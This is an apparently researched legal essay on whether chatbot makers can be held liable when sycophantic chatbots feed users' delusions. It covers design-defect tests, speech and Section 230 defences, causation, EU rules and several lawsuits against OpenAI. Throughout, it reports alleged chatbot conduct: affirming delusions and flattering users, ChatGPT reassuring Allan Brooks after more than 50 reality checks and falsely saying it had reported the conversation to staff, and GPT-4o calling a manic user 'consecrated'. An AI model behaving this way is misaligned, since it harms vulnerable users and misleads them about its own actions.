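A hypothetical example illustrates the risk-benefit test. A chatbot has 100 million users, and a less agreeable design would prevent 600 serious delusional episodes a year. If the average episode causes $200,000 of harm, the safer design would prevent $120 million of harm a year. It would cost the maker $20 million a year in extra computing. It would also be less pleasant to use and would sometimes treat healthy people as if they were ill.

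| Value each user loses per year | Total cost of the safer design | Harm prevented | Original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $70 million | $120 million | Defective |
| $1 | $120 million | $120 million | Borderline |
| $2 | $220 million | $120 million | Not defective |

Jurors have to make the same comparison, though they don't do sums like this. Nobody knows the real figure for the first column. Safer models are already on sale, so such a design is feasible, but that doesn't show how much ordinary users lose by it.

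If the evidence at trial can't establish that figure either, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In California, once Tom has shown that the design caused his delusion, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so the maker loses. In a state that follows the *Restatement*, Tom has to prove that the alternative design was reasonable, so he loses.

The parties would also argue about what counts as a benefit. Users' enjoyment of flattery presumably counts, as the pleasure of driving a fast car does. The maker's extra revenue from users who stay longer is a more doubtful benefit, because the factors in *Barker* concern the cost of a safer design and its effects on the product and consumer, not the loss of customers to a more flattering competitor.

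National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Nobody programmed any particular reply into a chatbot, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that developers have "no idea" at a precise level why a model produces the words it does, so it may be hard to say which part of the design was at fault. But jurors can compare one whole version with another, just as they could find that one tyre bursts more often than another without fully understanding rubber. OpenAI has also traced the April 2025 surge in flattery to particular changes in training.

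### The duty to warn

Even under strict liability, California only requires a maker to warn of risks that it knew about or that the best generally recognised science of the time would have revealed. Tom's lawyer could cite Østergaard's 2023 editorial even if nobody at OpenAI had read it, but a single editorial proposing a hypothesis was hardly generally recognised science. The failure-to-warn claim is much stronger for conversations after the reports and emails of 2025.

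A helpful warning is also hard to write. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes is much weaker than the warning in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, and even that one didn't protect every user. Tom might take a warning seriously on the first day, but by the sixth week he may think the neighbours put it there. Under the *Restatement*, a maker can't substitute a warning for a safer design that it could reasonably have adopted, which is a sensible rule for risks like this.

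Warning users about a product is different from warning the possible victims of a dangerous user. Law360 reports that OpenAI denies that it had a duty that could have prevented the Florida State University shooting. The usual precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. The court relied on the relationship between therapist and patient, and it is unclear whether a company has a comparable relationship with its users. Jane Doe has a better argument because she says she had warned OpenAI about her stalker.

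### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading decision on chatbots and product liability came in a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had become attached to a chatbot on the app Character.AI that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge, refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

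According to Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical analysis by a law professor, Conway made these rulings:

- The app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, and not from the "ideas or expressions" in it.
- The defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
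- Garcia could sue for failure to warn, since she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.
- She could also sue Google as the maker of a component, on the allegation that the underlying model came from there.
- The defendants could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but Conway was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech.
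- Garcia could not sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough and was not directed at her.

Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. She also left the speech question open, and in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled, and it closed the case, according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026). No jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

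### Product or service?

Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services. A patient injured by a surgeon, for example, normally has to prove negligence. OpenAI's filings in California describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", as National Law Review points out, although the proceedings are titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

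The company can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product, although the physical book was, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court worried that strict liability for every mistake would make authors afraid to share ideas.

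But the court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. So the decision most often cited for OpenAI's side does not rule out the opposite conclusion. A chatbot seems closer to the encyclopedia when it gives false information about a mushroom, and closer to a faulty compass when it agrees with whatever the user says about the mushroom.

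Courts have differed in recent cases on whether to treat social media as a product. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because the platform was "more akin to a service than a product". That year a federal judge refused to classify whole platforms and instead considered each disputed function separately, and the court in *Garcia* took a similar approach to a chatbot. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models, because they have typically viewed software as a service.

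Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's replies. The distinction is harder to apply to sycophancy, which exists only in the replies. Goldman calls the distinction "illusory" and argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

He is right that jurors in a sycophancy case would have to read what the chatbot wrote. But sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users, not an idea. A fully sycophantic chatbot tells users who trust vaccines that they are safe and users who distrust them that they are dangerous, so a rule against sycophancy wouldn't favour either opinion. A plaintiff would therefore do better to challenge the training that made the chatbot agreeable than the sentence about a "billion-pound brain".

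According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), it would be "dispositive" if a court agreed that ChatGPT is a service. Such a ruling would dispose of strict liability claims, but negligence claims don't require a product.

### Output as protected speech

The First Amendment is a greater danger to the plaintiffs because it can defeat negligence claims too. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, most such claims will fail unless the plaintiff can prove incitement. Incitement requires that the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed, which is rarely true of a chatbot's maker.

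American courts have repeatedly refused to hold publishers and artists liable for what their audiences did. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court held that the First Amendment barred the claim and that the suicide was not a foreseeable result of the songs.

The closest precedent involving delusion is *Watters v. TSR* (1990). A mother in Kentucky sued the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons* after her son's suicide, alleging that he had become so absorbed in the game that he lost touch with reality, and that the publisher should have warned that it could be dangerous for mentally fragile players. The appeals court ruled against her under ordinary negligence law, without deciding the free speech question. It was reluctant to make a publisher responsible for finding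 out which of its customers were fragile, a concern much like the surveillance objection to a duty to protect vulnerable chatbot users.

A chatbot's maker differs in at least two ways from the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons*, which sold everyone the same rulebook and never learned what happened in their games. A chatbot receives each user's messages and can respond to signs of illness in them. Its replies can also affirm a particular user's delusion, which a rulebook can't do. These differences make harm easier to foresee and prevent, but they don't show that a chatbot's replies aren't speech.

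Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong on that point. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and he replies that speech is words strung together. He also criticises her for not discussing *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that Roblox addicts its players and wrote that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful."

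Goldman's view is more plausible about the words themselves. If a government ordered chatbots to praise the president, most people would call it censorship, and it would be odd to reply that no speech was involved. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar argument, that without protection a government could allow chatbots to recognise only two genders.

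But courts can protect speech and still allow some lawsuits over it, such as those for fraud or bad legal advice. A court protected *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in part because it wanted authors to be free to publish their ideas. A company that trains its chatbot to agree with everyone has a weaker claim to be publishing its own ideas. The mirror argument weakens that claim further, because a chatbot that only reflects the user isn't expressing the company's opinions.

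The Character.AI defendants avoided this problem by relying on the rights of listeners, who may want to hear something no matter who wrote it. That argument is good when a user has asked for a story about a prophet, but less convincing when the listener was deceived about what he was hearing. Even Goldman is uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive messages that a boy allegedly used to harm himself.

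### Section 230 and claims about design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the man but not Facebook. A company loses this protection for anything it helped to create or develop.

A chatbot maker's Section 230 defence is close to the mirror argument's content claim. If the chatbot only repeated what the user had typed, its maker could say that the information was the user's. But a chatbot writes its own sentences, and it would be very hard to argue that Soelberg provided the demonic sigil. Even when a reply only echoes the user's words, it adds an endorsement that the user didn't write. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* considers the defence highly unlikely to succeed.

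Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men had died in a car that reached 123 miles per hour, and their parents sued Snap. They alleged that a Snapchat filter that showed users how fast they were moving encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of the filter and not as the publisher of anyone's message.

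A California judge applied similar reasoning to social media in November 2025. The judge again rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In March 2026, a jury found against Meta and YouTube in the case of a young woman known as K.G.M., who said features that kept her using their apps had harmed her mental health.

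The K.G.M. verdict shows that a jury will hold companies responsible for psychological harm from the design of software, even when other people created much of what the user saw. It doesn't show that an app is a product, because the judge had dismissed the strict liability claims in 2023 and the jury decided the case on negligence. A sycophancy claim is harder to separate from content than a claim about endless scrolling, but Section 230 is less of an obstacle to it because the company's own model wrote the replies.

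### The coordinated cases in California

Most of the important cases about delusion are now in San Francisco, in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, where one judge handles the questions shared by similar cases from different counties. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, covered twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a judge took over. The plaintiffs include Allan Brooks, whose delusion concerned mathematics, and Adam Raine's parents. OpenAI supported coordination, and Raine's parents opposed it.

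*California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in March that the state's Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate an initial ten product liability suits over ChatGPT. More have followed. Four further suits from October 2026 should join them, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

The plaintiffs who petitioned for coordination listed the features they consider defective: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, efforts to prolong conversations, and constant availability. These features are not equally promising grounds for a claim. Constant availability benefits almost everyone, and it is hard to imagine a jury finding it defective. Sycophancy has fewer benefits and the most evidence against it. The petition describes sycophancy as designed to "mirror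 and affirm user emotions", so the plaintiffs themselves use the mirror metaphor to describe the defect.

One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December 2026, his father says that ChatGPT made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. The count doesn't show who introduced the words or how the chatbot used them, but the full logs should show this at trial. According to KQED, the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

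In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on whether the federal case should give way to related ones in state court, and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

### Suits by the states

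Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, in what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first such suit by a state. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not. The alleged harms include encouraging paranoia and delusions, helping people plan violence or suicide, and giving dangerous medical advice. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They also complain about the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

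State consumer protection suits concern what a company told the public, so a state can often win without showing that a chatbot is a product or that a particular user would otherwise have stayed well. This avoids most of the mirror argument, because even if a man's delusion was his own, the company may still have advertised its chatbot as trustworthy while knowing that it flattered people. But the remedies are mainly penalties and court orders, which may change the product but won't necessarily compensate anyone who was ill.

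### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled by legislation some of the questions that American courts are still deciding. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it will cover a chatbot launched in 2027 but not GPT-4o conversations from 2025.

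Compensation is available for death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". American courts have traditionally been more hesitant to compensate mental harm without physical injury. A psychotic episode that doctors diagnosed and treated should qualify, but believing in a false mathematical discovery for three weeks, however embarrassing, probably would not unless it made the person ill.

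A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test resembles California's consumer expectations test, but without the restriction in *Soule*. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and a product's ability to keep learning after release. A company also remains liable for defects it introduces in later updates, which would matter in a case like that of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

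The directive also makes such cases easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It also has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though after 2025 that will be hard to argue about sycophancy.

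Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state is late, a user generally can't enforce it directly against a private company, so his rights will depend on the older national rules in the meantime.

The American dispute over whether bad information can make a product defective will continue in Europe. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that a delusional reply is also just bad information. The user would have to answer that the defect was in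 the software, which agreed with him whatever he said.

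## Prior illness, misuse and shared fault in product liability

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot's design was defective must still prove that the defect harmed him, and the maker can argue that the plaintiff should bear part of the loss. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend largely on causation. In court, the mirror argument therefore appears mostly as defences about causation and fault.

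OpenAI used several of these defences against Adam Raine's parents. It denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reports. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the company also said that Adam's misuse had "caused or contributed to" the harm. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but also that its software could repeatedly detect the danger while the conversations continued.

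### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is known as the "but for" test. According to the mirror argument, it would have. The plaintiff has to disprove this, but he only has to show that he would more likely than not have escaped the harm.

When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the but-for test would excuse whoever lit either one, because the house would have burned anyway. California therefore asks jurors whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning a contribution that was more than remote or trivial. It doesn't have to be the only cause. But the standard is less favorable to plaintiffs than it sounds, because outside cases like the two fires, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened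 without it.

A lot depends on what counts as the same harm. If a man would have become psychotic two years later anyway, he can still claim for the two years of health he lost.

Population figures alone favour the maker. Even on Scott Alexander's highest estimate, chatbots would account for at most about 9% of new cases of psychosis among young people, but a plaintiff who relied only on statistics would need more than 50%. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law rejected claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, because the evidence didn't show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

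But plaintiffs in chatbot cases will rely on more than statistics. Someone who became deluded during hundreds of hours with a chatbot that endorsed the delusion is far more likely than the average new patient to be among that 9%. Determining how much more likely would require his own records.

### When suicide or violence breaks the chain

Even a but-for cause can be too remote for liability. Suppose a chatbot keeps a man up all night, he leaves late for work, and a tree falls on him. The tree would not have hit him if he had gone to bed, but no court would hold the chatbot's maker liable. Proximate cause limits liability, roughly, to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. Delusion is an obvious risk of a chatbot that endorses delusions, so the rule matters mainly for harm resulting from what the user does next.

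American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation. California recognised an exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), under which a negligent defendant may be liable if he caused a mental illness that left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. The more a chatbot's maker stresses how ill the user was when he acted, the harder it is to call his suicide a free choice. The maker can still argue that it did not cause the illness, which returns the dispute to the but-for test.

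A user's violence can also break the chain of causation, unless it was foreseeable. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest encouraged exactly this kind of reckless driving.

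A chatbot that helps a user plan an attack is fairly close to that contest. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him. It is harder to prove that violence was foreseeable when the chatbot only agreed with the user that someone was an enemy.

### The thin-skull rule

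Under the thin-skull rule, a wrongdoer who injures an unusually fragile person has to pay for all the harm he caused, even if a healthier person would have suffered only a minor injury. The rule applies to mental as well as physical fragility.

*Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970) is close to the chatbot cases. A 14-year-old girl was physically unhurt in a minor car accident but soon began behaving strangely, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. The defence argued that she was already ill. She lost at trial, but a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury should have been allowed to find that the accident had triggered an illness to which she was predisposed. The court added that if she would probably have developed schizophrenia at some point anyway, the jury could consider that when setting damages.

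The rule settles the argument about Anna and Ben, the two imaginary users who talked to a chatbot all night for a month. A maker can't escape liability to Anna by pointing out that Ben stayed well. It has to show that Anna would have become ill without the chatbot, or how soon she would have. "Pre-existing problems", as David Sacks called them, are no defence by themselves, and the rule would protect most of the patients in the published case reports.

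### Products that harm only a few people

The thin-skull rule affects only how much a defendant owes once liable. It doesn't make a product defective. If one person in ten million has a dangerous reaction to a shampoo, the shampoo is probably not defective, and that person may recover nothing. A maker's lawyers would do better to argue that the product isn't defective than to attack the thin-skull rule.

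Most of the precedents concern allergies. In *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink* (1964), a New York court rejected the claim of a woman whose deodorant had given her a skin reaction, because she had not shown that she belonged to a substantial number or an identifiable class of people who would react to it. The *Third Restatement of Torts* similarly requires a warning about an ingredient only if a substantial number of people are allergic to it, but that number can be smaller when the harm is more severe.

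A maker can have a duty to warn even when its product harms very few users. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine that carried a risk of less than one in a million. A federal appeals court held that the maker should have ensured that he was warned, because the risk of paralysis was serious enough that he should have been able to decide for himself whether to take it. Alexander's lowest estimate of the risk for chatbot users, one in 100,000 each year, is more than ten times as high.

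That is a good argument for a warning but a weaker one for a different design. The vaccine was well worth having despite the risk, and jurors might decide the same about an agreeable chatbot. They would have to weigh all the harm it does to fragile users, who are part of the public it serves, against what everyone else would lose under a different design.

The number of people at risk also matters less when the maker can identify them. Michael Lines, a California man with bipolar disorder who is suing OpenAI, noted in a statement that more than 80 million people worldwide live with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*). Nobody knows what share of them a chatbot would harm, but they are an identifiable class, and psychiatrists have named people prone to psychosis as the group to worry about since 2023.

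A user may even reveal that he is at risk. In *Livingston v. Marie Callender's* (1999), a man with asthma asked a waitress whether the soup contained monosodium glutamate. She said it didn't, and he had a severe reaction after eating it. A California court allowed him to pursue a claim that the restaurant had failed to warn him. Someone who tells a chatbot about his diagnosis and asks whether he is deluded has done much the same.

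Makers can also invoke a California rule on negligence claims for emotional distress alone, under which courts ask whether a "normally constituted" person could have coped with the distress. A maker can argue that most people would cope with a chatbot that called them a prophet. The plaintiff would answer that a diagnosed psychotic episode is an illness, not just distress.

### Misuse and the terms of use

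A maker has to design for how people will really use its product. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm.

By that standard, very little of what deluded users do is misuse. Talking for ten hours, confiding a diagnosis and asking about God are foreseeable, and so is role-play, which many chatbots offer as a feature. Users who disguise a dangerous request as fiction have a weaker case. But companies have known for years that users do this, so the disguise would usually reduce their damages rather than end their claims.

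OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. That ban shows that the company expected people to ask. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". The clause may help to show that a user was careless, but it is unlikely to defeat a strict liability claim for personal injury, because California's Supreme Court held in 1964 that a seller could not escape such a claim by limiting its liability in a contract.

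The reliance clause is especially ill suited to a deluded user. His delusion keeps him from checking the chatbot's output against other sources, and he claims that the chatbot helped cause the delusion.

### Dividing the damages

Under comparative fault, if both sides were at fault, the jury assigns each a percentage of the fault and reduces the damages by the plaintiff's share. California has applied this rule to strict product liability since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), in which a driver died after being thrown from his car. General Motors had evidence that he had been drinking and wasn't wearing a seat belt.

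A prior illness has no share of the fault, but it can reduce the damages if it would have caused some of the harm anyway. Jurors should subtract that harm first, then divide the rest among the parties at fault.

Suppose Ruth, the imaginary user who told a chatbot that she had been psychotic and had stopped taking her medication, relapses and loses $1 million in wages, medical bills and suffering. The maker's liability depends on what the jury believes:

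| Without the chatbot, Ruth would have... | Harm it caused | Ruth's fault | Maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed well | $1,000,000 | None | $1,000,000 |
| Stayed well | $1,000,000 | 25% | $750,000 |
| Had a milder relapse costing $400,000 | $600,000 | 25% | $450,000 |
| Relapsed just as badly | None | – | Nothing |

Under the thin-skull rule, Ruth's earlier illness makes no difference in the top row. The bottom row represents the mirror argument's causal claim and is the only row in which the maker pays nothing. If Ruth were 60% at fault in the second row, she would still receive $400,000 in California, but nothing in the many states that bar recovery by a plaintiff who was more at fault than the defendant.

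In the third row, the maker has probably used one fact twice. Ruth's decision to stop her medication helps to show that she would have relapsed anyway, and it is also why the jury found her at fault. Her lawyer should object if any of the 25% is for harm that the jury already excluded when it took off the $400,000. Whether stopping was a fault at all depends on her state of mind at the time, and many courts make some allowance for a plaintiff's mental illness.

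### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, has the best answer to the claim that the illness came first. His amended complaint, *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (Tech Justice Law Project), alleges that he had no sign or diagnosis of mental illness before May 2025, when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. No trial has tested his allegations or those in the other suits.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT named his theory "chronoarithmics" and told him the theory could break the encryption protecting global payments. He spent more than 300 hours on it in 21 days. Over four weeks he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. When he reported that his brother thought he was manic, ChatGPT replied that he was not. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of it being real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and his belief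 in it began to weaken.

This is unusually good evidence about what would have happened with a different chatbot, because a contrary answer persuaded the same man. He may have been ready for it by then, since security agencies had not replied to his warnings. Gemini also answered a fresh question, without weeks of earlier praise in the conversation. But if even one of the 50 reality checks could have had the same effect in the first week, most of the damage was avoidable.

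Brooks's quick recovery could weaken his claim, though. Psychiatry defines a delusion as a fixed belief, and his gave way when another chatbot disagreed, so OpenAI could argue that he was badly misled but never deluded in the psychiatric sense. He would then have trouble claiming for a psychiatric injury, and would be left with claims for lost work and damage to his reputation, which product liability law covers less generously.

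OpenAI can argue comparative fault because Brooks ignored his brother and wrote to the National Security Agency before asking a mathematician. Brooks can respond that he checked 50 times, which few people would do.

The complaint also relies on an independent investigator, who ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers over one long conversation. The classifiers flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages. This result, like an email in which an OpenAI support agent conceded "a critical failure in the safeguards", is more relevant to whether ChatGPT was defective than to how the defect affected Brooks. ChatGPT's own statement that it had "reinforced a narrative" is very weak evidence, because Brooks was accusing it by then and a sycophantic chatbot can be expected to agree with an accuser too. It also told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI's staff, which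 it had no way of doing.

### Michael Lines

Lines's suit, filed in July 2026, directly raises the thin-skull rule. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) states that he had a traumatic brain injury in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. On 10 February 2025, he had a manic episode on a flight to Chicago that led the crew to divert the plane to Denver. The conversations at the centre of the complaint began on 1 March, when he told GPT-4o that he believed he was "the son of man".

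He was manic before the chatbot said anything the complaint treats as seriously harmful, and he doesn't claim otherwise. In the statement reported by So, he says that the AI "exacerbated" his episode. His lawyers have to prove that GPT-4o prolonged a manic episode that might have ended in weeks, or made it more dangerous, and that the episode would not have led to his suicide attempt at the end of March without the chatbot. Doctors' notes from February and the length of any earlier episodes would be important evidence.

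His best evidence is that he kept doubting. On 1 March he wrote that he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion", and GPT-4o replied that doubt was "part of the journey". On 22 March he accused it of "GPT manipulation", and according to the complaint it tried to prove that it was real. The next day it told him, "You're not crazy. You're consecrated." He had told it about his diagnosis and medication months before. In January it had advised him to see a doctor or dentist about his tongue, so it was able to refer him to a professional.

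OpenAI can cite Lines's recovery in its defense. He recovered with professional help, even though he kept talking to GPT-4o almost daily in April and May and it allegedly kept calling him divine. That suggests treatment mattered more than the chatbot, at least by then. It doesn't show whether he would have reached treatment sooner if GPT-4o had directed him to it in March.

His suit therefore fits the third row of Ruth's table better than the first. The unusual-sensitivity defence looks weak against him, since bipolar disorder is common and he had disclosed it. OpenAI has said publicly that its models encourage users to seek help, but that claim will have to be checked against the logs.

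### The Soelberg deaths

Two estates are suing over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, and the same defences affect the two claims very differently.

Soelberg's own estate is suing in federal court. *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, a page by its lawyers, Hagens Berman, says that his mental health began to decline in 2018, with a divorce, unsafe drinking and suicidal behaviour. The lawyers describe a "delusional world that Mr. Soelberg was more than ready to believe", which concedes his vulnerability and means they are relying on the thin-skull rule. The estate must still show that, after seven years of decline, he would not have killed himself without ChatGPT, and a jury could assign him a large share of the fault. Some courts also refuse claims that rest on the plaintiff's own serious crime.

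The estate of his mother, Adams, is suing in state court in one of the cases listed in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that Adams was 83 and never used ChatGPT. She didn't misuse the product, accept its terms of use or have a delusion of her own, so a defence based on the victim's conduct doesn't apply to her. California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which the court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they can't inspect the product or choose a safer one.

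Soelberg's fault in killing his mother can still reduce what OpenAI pays. Under a 1986 California law, a defendant may have to pay all of a victim's financial losses but only its own share of other losses, such as the family's loss of her companionship. Suppose the financial losses are $200,000, the other losses are $2 million, and a jury puts 30% of the fault on OpenAI and 70% on Soelberg. OpenAI would pay the full $200,000 plus 30% of the $2 million, or $800,000 in total. The killing happened in Connecticut, so a court may first have to decide whether California's rules apply.

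Causation is the weak point in Adams's case. ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that Adams was watching him and affirmed his belief that she had tried to poison him. But the publicly available chats contain no discussion of Soelberg killing her or himself. His illness might have made her a target anyway, since paranoid people often suspect those they live with. In its complaint, her estate accepts that the "seed" of the delusion was his but blames ChatGPT for building it into a universe, which applies the shared-delusion view to legal liability.

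OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" in the statement Collins and colleagues quote, but did not address the merits of the case. Its March 2026 motion in the federal case was procedural. OpenAI argued that two suits over the same events would waste the courts' time, according to *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

In April, Judge Seeborg let the federal case go ahead alongside the state one, without deciding liability. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. What OpenAI knew about the risk of suicide may also differ from what it knew about the risk of violence. One estate could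 therefore win and the other lose on the same chat logs.

### The evidence that would decide these cases

The full chat logs matter most, and the maker has them. Adams's estate says that OpenAI has declined to hand over Soelberg's complete history. In the Raine case, OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family's complaint used "selective portions" of Adam Raine's chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. Both objections are reasons to produce the complete logs, which would show who introduced each idea, how often the chatbot recommended help, and whether the user's beliefs hardened before or after the chatbot agreed with them.

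The same OpenAI statement refers to "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health, and any defendant will look for such facts in medical records. A plaintiff who sues over his state of mind generally gives up the privacy of his psychiatric records about it, which may deter some people with good claims. The records can also help a plaintiff. If Lines's earlier episodes were short and he had never attempted suicide, that would be evidence that something was different in March 2025.

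Internal test results would show whether and when OpenAI had measured how its models answered users with delusions, and whether a safer version was ready. They would mainly be evidence of whether the model was defective and what the company could foresee. They could also support causation if the company had compared how real users fared with two versions of the model, something outsiders can't do.

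Experts would then have to say what the user would have done with a safer chatbot. They could test part of this by sending Brooks's requests for a reality check, each with the conversation that preceded it, to a model that rarely endorses delusions, and counting the honest answers. They would have to judge whether he would have believed those answers in the first week, and the best guide is how he reacted to Gemini.
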